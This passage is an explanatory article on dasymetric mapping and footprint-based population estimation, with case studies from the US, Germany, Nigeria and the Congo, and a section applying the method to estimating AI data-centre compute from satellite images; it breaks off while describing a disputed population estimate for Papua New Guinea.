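# Dividing known totals by visible footprints, and estimating undeclared AI computing capacity from satellite images

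## Dividing a known total and estimating an unknown one

Dasymetric mapping divides a known total for a large area among smaller areas inside it, using other data about where the thing counted is likely to be. It is usually used for population. A census office publishes the number of people in a district. To estimate how many of them live beside a river or a chemical plant, a geographer splits the district into small squares and gives each square a share of the total according to how much housing it contains. Housing is a proxy here, meaning a visible feature that stands in for a quantity nobody can count from above.

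Analysts outside the AI industry now use similar evidence to estimate computing capacity. Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips, which they keep by the thousand in data centres, and large data centres are easy to see in satellite images. An analyst can use a data centre's roof, cooling machinery and electrical equipment to roughly estimate how much computing it could support. This is useful when the owner has reported nothing, and as a check when the owner has. But nobody has a trusted total for chips like the one a census office has for people. The analyst has to build the total from the proxies, and this changes which mistakes matter.

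### Moving a count from one set of areas to another

Geographers call the general problem areal interpolation. *Increasing the Accuracy of Urban Population Analysis With Dasymetric Mapping* (Mennis, 2015) describes it as transforming data from one set of spatial units to another, for example from counties to river basins. The source zone is the area with a known count, and the target cells are the small areas that receive shares of that count. The shares must add up to the count, which is called the control total.

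"Dasymetric" means density-measuring. Maantay, Maroko and Herrmann (2007), in *Mapping Population Distribution in the Urban Environment*, find a rudimentary version in a world population map of 1833, but the Russian geographer Benjamin Semenov-Tian-Shansky developed the method itself. Petrov (2008), in *Setting the Record Straight*, dates it to 1911, and his later archival study, *One Hundred Years Of Dasymetric Mapping* (2012), dates the first maps made with it to 1919. Forty-seven sheets of a dasymetric map of European Russia followed between 1923 and 1927, according to *Dazimetric Maps of V.P. Semenov-Tyan-Shansky* (2015). English-language accounts often start with a 1936 article by the American John Kirtland Wright, although the journal that printed it had reviewed the Russian work ten years earlier. Few people outside cartography noticed the method until the 1990s, when mapping software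 and satellite land data became easy to get.

The simplest way to divide a count is area weighting, which uses no proxy. A cell that covers a tenth of the source zone gets a tenth of the people. The Gridded Population of the World, one of the standard global population datasets, uses this method. *The spatial allocation of population* (Leyk, Gaughan and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that the method is consistent and requires few resources, but calls its assumption of even spread a gross simplification. *Improving intelligent dasymetric mapping population density estimates at 30-meter resolution* (Baynes, Neale and Hultgren) gives the example of a census unit that is nearly all wildlife refuge with a little urban land, where area weighting would place most of the residents in the refuge.

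The American geographer Waldo Tobler published a smoother alternative in 1979, called pycnophylactic interpolation. In his lecture slides, *Geographical Interpolation*, he explains it with clay. Each district is a slab of clay in its own colour. The slab's volume represents the number of people and its height represents their density, so the map begins as a set of blocks with cliffs at the borders. Someone then smooths the cliffs with a spatula, without moving any clay from one district into another. A computer does this by laying a grid over the map and repeatedly pulling each cell towards the average of its neighbours, while holding every district to its original total, until the surface settles.

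The rule about the clay is volume preservation. Dasymetric mapping follows it too, so the cell values in a source zone must sum exactly to the control total. In a worked example in *GIS, a transformational approach* (2025), the population is 409,941 both before and after smoothing. Methods that interpolate between points do not generally preserve totals. Tobler reproduces a comparison by Wolf Rase on German data, in which eleven of fifteen such methods missed the regional totals by more than 10 per cent on average, against 1.9 per cent for Tobler's. That error should in principle be zero, and presumably comes from fitting irregular regions to a grid.

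Smoothing still assumes that neighbouring places resemble each other, and it uses no evidence about where people live. Tobler advises mapmakers who have aerial photographs to first cut the lakes, forests and industrial zones out of the districts and assign them no people, which is a basic form of dasymetric mapping.

### Allocation

The full method replaces that yes-or-no cut with a graded proxy. Let T be the control total, f the footprint of housing in a cell (the ground area it covers) and w a weight for how densely people occupy that sort of housing. Then

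cell value = T × (f × w in the cell) ÷ (sum of f × w over every cell in the source zone)

Suppose a source zone has 900 people and three cells, with 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 square metres of housing. If the housing is all alike, every weight is 1 and the denominator is 9,000. The first cell gets 900 × 1,000 ÷ 9,000 = 100 people, and the second and third get 300 and 500.

Doubling every weight doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the three cells still get 100, 300 and 500. The same is true of any common factor, so the mapmaker only needs to know how densely populated one kind of housing is relative to another, not how many people live on a square metre of either. When Mennis mapped Philadelphia, he gave low-density residential land a weight of 0.30, high-density residential land 0.35 and everything else zero, and admitted that the figures were somewhat arbitrary. Weights of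 30, 35 and zero would have produced the same map.

Relative weights do matter. If the third cell in the example consists of towers that hold twice as many people per square metre of ground, its weight should be 2, and the correct division is about 64, 193 and 643. A mapmaker who misses the towers puts 143 people in the wrong place. Yet they remain in the zone: each person wrongly taken from one cell turns up in another, and the errors sum to zero. (How large such errors get when real censuses meet real buildings is the next section's subject.)

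Practitioners take care to assign the whole of a known total. *A Vector Analytical Framework for Population Modeling*, by Moehl, Weber and McKee of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, divides the known population of a college campus among its buildings by footprint area. Non-residential buildings should get nobody, but the laboratory's method gives them an area of 0.0000001 instead of zero. This has no practical effect on a campus with residential buildings. If the land records show none, the method assigns the whole population to the lecture halls and offices, because the control total includes those people and they have to be placed somewhere.

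This method depends on the control total being right, and the finished map would not reveal an error in it. Suppose 1,200 people live in the example zone and the census missed 300. The map will still show 100, 300 and 500, and its sum will match the official figure. Adding up the cells tests only the mapmaker's division. As Leyk and colleagues note, the makers of population grids accept the census as accurate and inherit its faults. *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?* cites national censuses spoiled by negligence and others in which officials deliberately miscounted groups for political ends. Countries with the weakest counts therefore get the least accurate grids, as *Gridded population survey sampling* points out, even though they most need good ones. Researchers also often test a grid against finer figures from the same census that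 supplied its total, and so probably overstate its accuracy, according to Schug, Frantz and colleagues (2021) in *Gridded population mapping for Germany based on building density, height and type*.

### Estimation

Schug and colleagues also state the limit of the whole approach, that dasymetric mapping is "impossible when the total population is unknown". Without a T there is nothing to divide. What remains possible is estimation from footprints:

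estimated total = sum over all cells of (f × d)

where d is an absolute density, such as people per square metre of housing. The formula looks like a piece of the previous one, and it is in fact the bottom of the fraction with weights that now carry units. But there is no longer a top for errors to cancel against. In the example, a density of 0.10 people per square metre gives 900 people. A density of 0.12 gives 1,080. Double the density and the population doubles.

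| | First cell | Second cell | Third cell | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing footprint (square metres) | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Allocation of 900, every weight 1 | 100 | 300 | 500 | 900 |
| Allocation of 900, every weight 2 | 100 | 300 | 500 | 900 |
| Allocation of 900, weight 2 in third cell only | 64 | 193 | 643 | 900 |
| Allocation of 1,200, every weight 1 | 133 | 400 | 667 | 1,200 |
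| Estimation, density 0.10 | 100 | 300 | 500 | 900 |
| Estimation, density 0.12 | 120 | 360 | 600 | 1,080 |

Schug and colleagues used both methods to map the population of Germany, with the same satellite-derived maps of buildings. For the estimate, they calculated the number of people in each 10-metre by 10-metre square. They subtracted 3 metres from the building height for the roof and divided the rest by 4.5 metres per storey to get the number of floors. They multiplied the number of floors by the ground area covered by housing, then by 0.8 to exclude walls and staircases, and divided the result by the average living space per person. By this method, a square wholly covered by a 12-metre apartment block has two floors and 160 square metres of living space, enough for four people at 40 square metres each.

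The estimate for Germany was 78.5 million people, about 5 per cent below the official 82.8 million, which is a respectable result for a method that doesn't use the official total. Its weakness is that the result depends on the assumed living space per person. For the same buildings, applying Saarland's figure to the whole country gave 74.5 million inhabitants, and applying Brandenburg's gave 84.9 million. Changing the factor of 0.8 to 0.7 would also lower the estimate by almost ten million people, but it would not affect an allocation of a known total, where the factor multiplies every cell equally and cancels out.

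Density errors that vary randomly from building to building tend to average out over a country, but an error common to all the buildings remains, however many the analyst measures and however sharp the images are. Correcting it requires estimating the density from places where someone has made a count, and having reason to think the uncounted places are similar.

### From a building to its computing

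An AI data centre has several such densities, linked together. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes long corridors of racks, each holding several dozen computers together with network switches, power supplies and backup batteries. The computers that matter are servers built around AI chips; a common model from Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, contains eight. None of this is visible from above, but the equipment that keeps it running is. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so banks of fans and chillers sit on the roof or along the walls. Backup generators, each about the size of a shipping container, stand in rows outside. A substation lowers the voltage from the transmission lines.

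Stargate Abilene, a data center in Texas for the AI company OpenAI, will need as much electricity as the population of Seattle and a plot larger than 450 soccer fields, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps the main public database of such sites and estimates their power partly from satellite images of the cooling equipment.

Estimating the chips in a data centre from its exterior relies on estimating its power, but "the power of a data centre" can mean several things. Epoch AI distinguishes four nested measures. The smallest is the power the chips draw. Server power adds the ordinary processors and storage, and IT power adds the rest of the IT equipment, including the switches between servers. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness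 (PUE), which cannot fall below 1. At a PUE of 1.3, a site needs another 30 megawatts for every 100 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the 99 sites in the database had 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power in 2026, a PUE of about 1.3. Both figures are capacities. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, so an estimate based on an electricity bill would be lower than one based on a count of the cooling units.

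To go from chips to power, Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses the formula

facility power = rated power per chip × number of chips × system overhead × PUE

with an overhead of 1.82 for everything else in the IT equipment. The H100, an Nvidia chip of 2022 that has become the industry's yardstick, has a rated power of 700 watts. Ten thousand of them draw 7 megawatts, their IT equipment as a whole 12.7 megawatts, and a facility with a PUE of 1.2 about 15.3. For a rougher count of all the AI chips sold by the major manufacturers as of 2025, Epoch AI folded both overheads into a single factor of 2.5 and arrived at some 30 gigawatts.

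An outside observer has to work backwards through the formula, from power to the number of chips. At 15.3 megawatts, a PUE of 1.2 gives 10,000 chips, while a PUE of 1.4 gives about 8,600. Both estimates assume that the chips are H100s, which the images cannot show.

Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the peak computing speed of one H100. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. A site's AI compute capacity is the sum of these values. Epoch AI's *Methodology* includes only AI chips in this sum, not other computers on the campus.

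The number of H100-equivalents per megawatt is thus the counterpart of people per square metre, but it changes much faster than living space in Saarland. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that Nebraska site at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power in September 2026 and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts for 2028, nearly three times as much computing per megawatt. Most of Epoch AI's capacity figures are based on a site's power and the efficiency of the chips its owner is thought to use. A few owners have disclosed their chips, and their sites serve the same purpose as counted districts in population estimates.

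The last step is to estimate training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, from capacity. Training compute is the capacity multiplied by the running time and by the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. Ten thousand H100s at full speed for 90 days would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. At a third of peak, a plausible rate for a real training run, they would perform 5 × 10²⁵. They might also spend the 90 days answering customers' questions instead of training a model. Capacity limits how much training a site could have done in a given period, but images of the building can't show how much it did.

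### Undeclared, unlocated and hidden

Three different things can stand between an observer and a set of chips, and discussions of "secret" data centres tend to run them together.

Capacity is undeclared when its owner has not reported it to the body or public in question. Plenty of undeclared capacity is at publicly known sites. A company may announce a campus but keep the number of chips private, as companies do with most commercial figures. An owner can also declare a site to a regulator without telling the public.

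Capacity is unlocated when chips are known to have been sold but an outside observer has not identified where they are. The amount therefore depends partly on how much the observer has searched. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* located about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 large American sites, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. The other 12.5 million were not necessarily hidden. Many were probably in smaller buildings, or in rented halls alongside other tenants' servers, where Epoch AI had not yet looked.

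Hidden capacity is the narrow case, in which the owner takes steps to keep others from finding it. It is usually undeclared and unlocated as well, but neither of those is evidence of hiding. Every formula above assumes that nobody arranges buildings to mislead the estimate. That holds for houses in a census, but an owner who wants to hide chips can choose a building that looks like a warehouse, or spread the chips over many small sites. A density learned from ordinary data centres will then give too low an estimate, as the owner intended.

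## Census counts divided among building footprints

Geographers have tested dasymetric mapping most thoroughly on population, because census agencies publish counts for both large and small zones, and anyone can use the small-zone counts to check how a large zone's total was divided. The United States is a good place to start because its Census Bureau divides the country into tracts, tracts into block groups, and block groups into blocks, and because Microsoft released a free map of nearly every building in the country in 2018.

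### From 125 million roofs to a population grid

*A 100 m population grid in the CONUS by disaggregating census data* (Huang et al., 2020) used Microsoft's map of building footprints to divide the population of the 48 contiguous states among squares 100 metres on a side. Microsoft had trained a neural network on five million labelled images to trace roofs in satellite photographs, and it traced 124,828,547 in these states. By Microsoft's figures, the network missed 6.5 per cent of real buildings, and 0.7 per cent of its footprints were not buildings.

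Many of the footprints belonged to offices, barns and warehouses, where nobody lives, and the footprint map did not show what each building was used for. Huang and colleagues took that information from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers draw and update. The volunteers had marked too few residential areas for the researchers to keep only the buildings inside them, so the researchers deleted every building inside an area marked as commercial, industrial, farm, park, military or something similar. They also deleted footprints smaller than 50 square metres, which were mostly garages and trailers, and those larger than 5,000 square metres, which were mostly commercial buildings. They chose both limits by looking at Google Earth.

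This removed only 6.7 per cent of the buildings but 18.1 per cent of the roof area, because shops and factories are big. In Addison, Texas, it also removed the residents that the untrimmed footprints had placed in three large commercial districts.

They tried weighting each cell by its number of buildings, its total footprint area, and the product of the two, with land area as a baseline. The control totals were the populations of 72,538 tracts, taken from a Census Bureau survey that ran from 2013 to 2017. Each cell received a share of its tract's population in proportion to its weight, and a cell that straddled a boundary was assigned to the tract that contained its centre. The finished grid has about 800 million cells, and the most populous holds 9,847 people.

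### Testing a grid against finer counts

Nobody has counted the residents of each 100-metre square in America, so researchers can't check the estimate for each cell directly. The standard test is to divide the census counts for coarse zones among the cells, add up the cells inside each finer zone, and compare each sum with the census count for that finer zone, which was not used in the division.

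Huang and colleagues divided tract populations and checked the results against 266,330 block groups. Spreading people evenly over the land gave an overall relative error of 52 per cent. Each of the three building weights brought it below 30 per cent. Footprint area did best, accounting for 79 per cent of the variation between block groups, against 76 per cent for the number of buildings and 34 per cent for land area. One reason may be that Microsoft's network sometimes merged neighbouring buildings, which lowers the count but hardly changes the area.

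The test requires dividing a tract's population among block groups, which is much easier than the actual task of dividing it among cells. An average tract contains fewer than four block groups but about 11,000 cells, so a method can do well on the test and still place people in the wrong cells.

Depsky, Cushing and Morello-Frosch (2022) used better local data to make CA-POP, a population grid of California described in *High-resolution gridded estimates of population sociodemographics from the 2020 census in California*. They had the boundaries and uses of 12.7 million tax parcels, the plots of land on which owners pay property tax. On small residential parcels, which held 87 per cent of the population, they spread people over the whole parcel. On large ones, such as farms, they used only the building footprints. In blocks without residential parcels, they spread people over any detected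 buildings. They used area weighting for the 0.3 per cent of Californians in blocks with neither.

To test the method, they used totals for the state's 25,607 block groups to estimate the populations of its blocks, which are about twenty times smaller, then compared the estimates with the blocks' census counts. The median error for populated blocks was 30.1 per cent, or about 23 people in a block of 75, compared with 46.4 per cent for area weighting. The largest percentage errors were in blocks with few residents, where an error of a few people is a large share of the total.

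The published grid starts from the block counts themselves, so the 30 per cent error does not apply to it. Its block totals are as accurate as the census, and its errors lie in how it distributes people within blocks, where there is no data to check them against. Depsky and colleagues point out that these errors should be smaller than those in the test, because a block leaves less area in which to misplace people.

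### Letting a model choose the weights

Huang and colleagues chose their weight by testing three. WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton that publishes population grids for most of the world, uses a random forest to learn the weights from the census. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a place, such as whether buildings cover more than a fifth of the land, or whether a main road runs within a kilometre. Each set of answers leads to a population density, which is the average for the census districts with those answers.

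WorldPop's *Global Demographic Data* (2025) describes the procedure. The training data are a country's census districts, each with its population density and its value for every proxy. The software builds 500 decision trees, each from a different random sample of districts and with a random choice of proxies at each split. The trees therefore make different errors, and their average is more stable than any single tree's prediction. For each 100-metre cell, the software averages the densities that the 500 trees predict from the cell's proxy values. These averages don't add up to the census count, so WorldPop uses them only as weights for dividing it, and an error common to a whole district cancels out.

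Another error remains because a random forest cannot predict a value above the highest in its training data, which here are district averages. Every district contains roads, parks and empty plots as well as homes, so even the most crowded district has a lower average density than its most crowded hectare. The most crowded cells therefore get too little weight, and some of their people are assigned to neighbouring cells.

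*How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?* measured this with an invented but realistic population for the Khomas region of Namibia, for which the true count in every cell was known. Even with perfect totals for the region's ten constituencies, the model's estimates were on average 34 people too low per 100-metre cell in slums and 7 too high in rural areas. The model placed about an eighth of the population in cells with no homes. With 300-metre cells that share fell to 1 per cent, so most of these people had been misplaced by only a short distance.

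WorldPop's current global product, Global 2, came out in September 2025 and covers 242 countries and territories for every year from 2015 to 2030. Its building maps combine footprints from Google and Microsoft with the built-up area and building volume in the Global Human Settlement Layer, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre makes from satellite images. The other proxies include land cover, roads, slope, climate and night-time lights. Global 2 places people only where its maps show buildings, whereas the older WorldPop grids put at least a small fraction of a person in every cell on land.

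The control totals are less reliable than direct census counts, because WorldPop projects them forwards from the last two rounds of counts and adjusts every country's total to match the United Nations' 2024 population estimates. Where a country has too few districts to train a random forest model, WorldPop uses one trained on a similar country.

The Joint Research Centre's own grid, GHS-POP, is much simpler. It divides each census count using a single proxy, which is built-up area in older releases and building volume in newer ones. It assigns no people to cells without detected buildings. Each value can be traced back to one count and one building layer, which is impractical with a model of 500 decision trees. But the distribution of people within each census area then depends entirely on that layer. Because WorldPop now also uses the layer as an input, agreement between the two grids is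 weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

A random forest also comes with a score for how well it fits the districts, but this score does not measure the accuracy of the map. At the launch of Global 2, WorldPop (2025) reported that its models explained 96.4 per cent of the variance in Namibia, which held a census in 2023, and 90.5 per cent in Ethiopia, which last held one in 2007. The Ethiopian figure can only describe a fit to projected counts. Even with a recent census, a model that fits well between districts may divide people poorly within them. Grippa, Linard and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Urban Population Distribution Models with Very-High Resolution Satellite Information*, tried eight random forests on Dakar, the capital of Senegal, and the one with the best score for fit did not put the most people in the right place.

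### Sharper images and the use of buildings

The Dakar study mainly tested how much sharper images improve population estimates. The researchers had population counts for individual neighbourhoods, which is rare for an African city. They merged these into 92 large zones, divided each zone's population among 100-metre cells, and checked the sums of the cells against the counts for 677 small zones.

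With a map of built-up land at 10-metre resolution, made from free satellite images, the errors in the small zones added up to 36.7 per cent of the population. With commercial images at half-metre resolution, they added up to 31.7 per cent. These totals count each misplaced person twice, in the zone that lost them and in the zone that gained them, so the share of people in the wrong zone is half of each figure.

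| Proxies used in Dakar | Sum of errors, as % of population | People in the wrong zone, % |
|---|---|---|
| Built-up land at 10 m | 36.7 | 18 |
| Built-up land at 0.5 m | 31.7 | 16 |
| Land use only | 33.5 | 17 |
| Built-up land at 10 m, with land use | 29.7 | 15 |
| Built-up land at 0.5 m, with land use | 28.2 | 14 |
| Buildings at 0.5 m in three height classes, with land use | 28.8 | 14 |
| 10 m built-up land, 0.5 m land cover and land use | 27.9 | 14 |

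Using images twenty times sharper put about one more person in forty in the right zone, a real but modest gain for the price. The coarse map combined with a map of land use did better than the sharp map alone. That comparison is imperfect, because Grippa and colleagues used simple proportions for the two maps of built-up land on their own and a random forest for everything else, and they had made the land-use map from the sharp images. Still, the result fits the lesson from Addison that an exact outline of an office block doesn't help someone who mistakes the building for flats.

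### Height, vacancy and missing buildings

Footprints also leave out height, so a map weighted by footprint assigns too few residents to towers and too many to lower buildings in the same tract. In the test by Huang and colleagues, New York State had one of the highest overall relative errors, at 32 per cent. The error was higher in New York City than in the rest of the state, and highest in Manhattan. In Dakar, though, sorting buildings into three height classes did not reduce the total error, so height seems to matter most where towers and low buildings share a source zone.

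A building's size also doesn't show how many people are at home. Fernández Noguerol (2025), in *Mapping the population of the Republic of Ireland at building level*, divided the Irish census among buildings by the number of postal addresses in each, which handles apartment blocks better than footprint does. But this method assumes that all households in a zone are the same size. Suppose a zone has as many flats as terraced houses, with 1.5 people in each flat and 3 in each house. Every address gets the average, 2.25, so the flats have 50 per cent too many people and the houses 25 per cent too few. Where a few flats stand among large family houses, the excess in the flats can reach 97 per cent.

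Empty homes cause the same kind of error, because the method assigns them people who live in occupied ones. About 2.8 per cent of the Irish residential addresses were vacant. These were probably unevenly spread, since empty homes tend to cluster in seaside villages and in some city blocks. If they were evenly spread, they would hardly affect the estimates. The address database marked no homes as holiday homes, probably because that field was badly filled in.

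Fernández Noguerol also summed the building estimates within each census zone and found a correlation of 0.999 between these totals and the official counts. The paper acknowledges that this checks only the arithmetic.

Missing footprints distort population estimates when they are clustered, because an even loss across a tract would leave each area's share of the count unchanged. Huang and colleagues found whole strips of buildings missing in some dense cities, and the method assigns the residents of such a strip to the rest of the tract. For small plots, Depsky and colleagues used whole parcels instead of footprints, partly to avoid this problem.

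*Population downscaling using high-resolution, temporally-rich U.S. property data* (2021) tested dividing census tract totals among block groups, using property records in place of footprints. The method put 10 per cent of people in the wrong block group in states with fairly complete records, and 22 per cent in seven states with large gaps in their records.

Good official maps reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Benefits of using address-based dasymetric mapping in micro-level census disaggregation*, Reiter, Jehling and Hecht used government data on 3.7 million residential buildings in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. After they filtered out small and non-residential buildings, 12,706 of the census's 100-metre squares had residents but no homes to allocate them to. The main cause was that the filter had also removed homes mistaken for other kinds of buildings.

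### A check from outside the census

All these tests compare a census with itself, so a village that the enumerators never reached doesn't count against the grid.

Dam builders also count the people they have to resettle. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, collected the resettlement counts that national authorities had reported for 307 reservoirs in 35 countries. For each reservoir, they took the population grids for a year well before the dam was finished, usually five to nine years, and added up the cells inside the outline of the future lake. They raised the sums by 23 per cent because outlines drawn from satellite images tend to be smaller than the full reservoir. Then they compared the sums with the reported counts.

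All five grids were far below the reported numbers: WorldPop by 53 per cent, the Gridded Population of the World by 65 per cent, GRUMP (which uses night-time lights) by 67 per cent, Oak Ridge's LandScan by 68 per cent and GHS-POP by 84 per cent. The Gridded Population of the World, which spreads people evenly, was closer to the reported numbers than three grids that use more evidence. GHS-POP showed almost nobody in several places from which dam authorities had moved more than a thousand people.

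Láng-Ritter and colleagues mostly blame the censuses, since all five grids use them. They note that Paraguay's 2012 census may have missed a quarter of the population, and they ask whether the official figure for the world's population is significantly too low.

The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. All five grids also start from counts for larger areas and spread the people across them. Reservoirs flood valley floors, which is often where the villages are in hilly country. A grid that spreads a district's people too evenly will put too few on the valley floor and too many on the slopes, even if the census is perfect. The dam study covered only the areas inside the reservoirs, so it cannot separate people the census missed from people the grid placed on the slopes.

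Only about 4 per cent of the dams in the international register have a resettlement figure, and the figure may be missing more often for dams that displaced nobody, which would bias the sample towards populated valleys. Two-thirds of the reservoirs in the sample are in China, but excluding them gave very similar results. Some of the reported figures are estimates. Láng-Ritter and colleagues suspect that dam authorities understate the figures to make projects look less harmful. If so, the grids missed even more people than the study found. The study is good evidence that the grids had too few people in these valleys, but much weaker evidence of how many people censuses miss worldwide.

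They offer a more specific cause for GHS-POP's poor result, a building mask that detects only about 4 per cent of rural buildings. That figure comes from a 2017 paper and may be out of date, since they tested the 2023 release. Better detection might not be enough. A grid from Meta that found 83 per cent of rural buildings in a Malawi test gave even lower rural populations than WorldPop and LandScan in a large comparison.

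The grids seem to be improving. WorldPop's shortfall shrank from about 80 per cent for 2000 to 32 per cent for 2010, the last year in the study. Six months after the study appeared, WorldPop (2025) announced Global 2 in a post that acknowledged part of the problem, though it was not a reply to the study. The post shows a rural area where the old grid placed people in a single cell, although houses are visible across the satellite image. WorldPop attributes such gaps to the images and algorithms of the time, which makes them failures of allocation. It separately warns that inaccurate input counts produce inaccurate grids.

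The 53 per cent figure can't be applied to the new grid, Global 2. The version of WorldPop that did best in the dam study assigned some people to all land, whether or not a satellite had detected a building there. Global 2 uses far better building maps, but it assigns no people to hamlets missing from those maps. It won't be clear whether estimates for remote villages have improved overall until someone repeats the test on reservoirs filled in the past few years.

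## Population estimates where the official count is missing or doubted

The Democratic Republic of the Congo last completed a census in 1984, and Lebanon in 1932. Afghanistan's only census, in 1979, covered two-thirds of its districts. To make a population grid from a census this old, analysts have to project the control total forwards through decades of births, wars and migration. *Spatially disaggregated population estimates in the absence of national population and housing census data* (Wardrop, Jochem and colleagues, 2018) proposed doing without the control total. It calls this approach bottom-up, as opposed to the top-down division of a census count. The approach estimates population from footprints, using densities measured by surveyors instead of densities assumed by the analyst.

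### Counting a sample of places

Surveyors first count everyone in several hundred small areas, called clusters. Statisticians then work out how a cluster's population depends on features mapped across the whole country, especially buildings. Finally, they apply that relationship to all the settled areas visible in satellite images and add up the results. Wardrop and colleagues put the cost at 3 to 15 US cents per person in the country, compared with one or two dollars per person for a full census in Africa.

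*National population mapping from sparse survey data* (Leasure, Jochem and colleagues, 2020) used this approach in Nigeria, which last held a census in 2006. In 2016 and 2017, survey teams counted the people in 1,141 clusters in 15 of the country's 37 states (including the capital territory). Each cluster covered about three hectares of settled land, roughly four football pitches. A settlement map made from half-metre satellite images distinguished rural, non-residential and several kinds of urban land, and the researchers chose clusters at random from each residential type within each state.

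The core of their model is

N ~ Poisson(D × A)

log D = α + β₁x₁ + … + β₆x₆ + scatter

where N is the number of people in a cluster, A is its settled area in hectares, and D is the number of people per settled hectare. The first line means that the count varies randomly around D × A. In the second, each x is a proxy, such as the density of schools or the usual size of a household, and each β is the strength of its effect. The scatter term allows for differences in density that the proxies don't explain. The remaining term, α, is the typical density, on a logarithmic scale, for that kind of settlement in that local government area.

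Most local government areas had no clusters, so the model estimated α in layers. For an area without clusters, it relied on settlements of the same type elsewhere in the state. For a state without clusters, it relied mainly on other states in its region, a grouping Leasure and colleagues had made by judgement. One of the six proxies was an older WorldPop grid based on the 2006 census. The model used this grid only to compare how dense places were, so the 2006 census total did not determine the new one.

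The estimate for Nigeria was 179.9 million people, with a 95 per cent interval from 160.4 million to 207.6 million. To get the interval, the software drew 10,000 plausible values for every grid cell, summed them into 10,000 national totals, and cut off the most extreme 5 per cent. The width of a state's interval depends heavily on whether surveyors went there. Kano, which had survey clusters, came out at 13.7 million, with an interval from 11.8 million to 16.1 million. Borno had no clusters, and its interval ran from 2.7 million to 11.0 million.

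Leasure and colleagues tested the model by predicting the population density of each tenth of the clusters from the other nine tenths. The predictions were wrong by 67 people per hectare on average, or 43 per cent. When they withheld a whole state at a time, the average error rose to 92 people per hectare, and the predictions were about 11 per cent too high overall. That excess would not average out over the country as random errors do, and 22 of the 37 states had no surveyed clusters, so the model had to predict them in the same way as the withheld states.

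Wardrop and colleagues cite a test in the Netherlands in which researchers fitted a model to a tenth of the country's census units, then predicted the population of the rest from the floor space or volume of their buildings. The median error was 18.3 per cent in the smallest units and 0.5 per cent for the whole country, which shows how well errors can average out in good conditions.

### When the map misses buildings

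Boo, Darin and colleagues (2022) used a similar model for five western provinces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in *High-resolution population estimation using household survey data and building footprints*. They measured density as people per hectare of building footprint. Survey teams had visited 926 clusters, containing nearly 80,000 households, in 2017 and 2018. For clusters withheld from the model, the predicted number of people was wrong by 29 per cent on average. The predictions accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in population between clusters but only 47 per cent of the variation in density, which means that much of the model's accuracy came from the measured footprint area in each cluster.

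Surprisingly, the measured density (people per hectare of roof) was higher in villages than in towns, partly because many town roofs cover shops and factories. In some rural clusters, cloud and smoke, probably from farmers burning off vegetation, had also hidden part of the village from the satellite. The surveyors counted everyone there but the map showed only some of the roofs, so the measured density was too high.

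Boo and colleagues discarded 14 clusters in which the map showed no buildings, because they could not calculate a density there. But their model assumes that nobody lives outside the mapped buildings, so it would give a population of zero to any similar settlement that the surveyors had not visited. The last census was in 1984, so they had no good official figures to check the totals against.

The Nigerian model had similar gaps. It set the population of non-residential land to zero, although later surveys found workers' housing and slums there, and it treated the surveyors' counts as free of error. Leasure and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty intervals don't account for errors in the counts or the settlement map.

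### One person per building

Suppose satellite images of a country show 2 million houses, and surveyors who visit 100 clusters find an average of 5 people per house. The estimate is 10 million people. If the true average is 6, the population is 12 million, and the estimate is 2 million too low. Better images would not reveal this error, because they supply only the number of houses, while the number of people per house comes from the survey sample.

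The interval may not reveal the error either. If the cluster averages have a standard deviation of 2 people per house, the standard error of the overall average across 100 clusters is 2 ÷ √100 = 0.2. The 95 per cent interval is then about 5 ± 0.4 people per house, or 9.2 to 10.8 million people. This accounts for chance in the choice of clusters, but not for surveyors who kept to villages near the road, where households happen to be smaller. Visiting 400 roadside clusters would narrow the interval to between 9.6 and 10.4 million, which would still exclude the true figure of 12 million.

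Houses missing from the images raise the number of people surveyors find per mapped house. Suppose now that every house has 5 people, but half of the 2 million houses stand in forest and the images show only half of the forest houses. The map then contains 1.5 million houses. Surveyors find 10 people per mapped house in the forest and 5 in open country.

| Where the surveyors go | People per mapped house | Estimate (true figure 10 million) |
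|---|---|---|
| Open country only | 5 | 7.5 million |
| Both, in proportion to the number of houses | 6.7 | 10 million |
| Forest only | 10 | 15 million |

The surplus of people per mapped house exactly offsets the houses missing from the map if the sample resembles the country. Otherwise, the estimate can be far too low or far too high, even if every surveyor counted correctly.

### The 17 million estimate for Papua New Guinea

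Wardrop and colleagues warned that people outside a country could use their approach to make competing claims about its population. Something similar happened in Papua New Guinea in December 2022, when *The Australian* reported on a leaked study by the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA). The study put the population at 17 million, compared with the government's figure of 9.4 million.

Papua New Guinea had no recent count to settle the matter. The 2000 census found 5.19 million people and the 2011 census found 7.28 million, but researchers consider the 2011 count botched, according to BenarNews' *Papua New Guinea head count begins amid census preparation concerns*.

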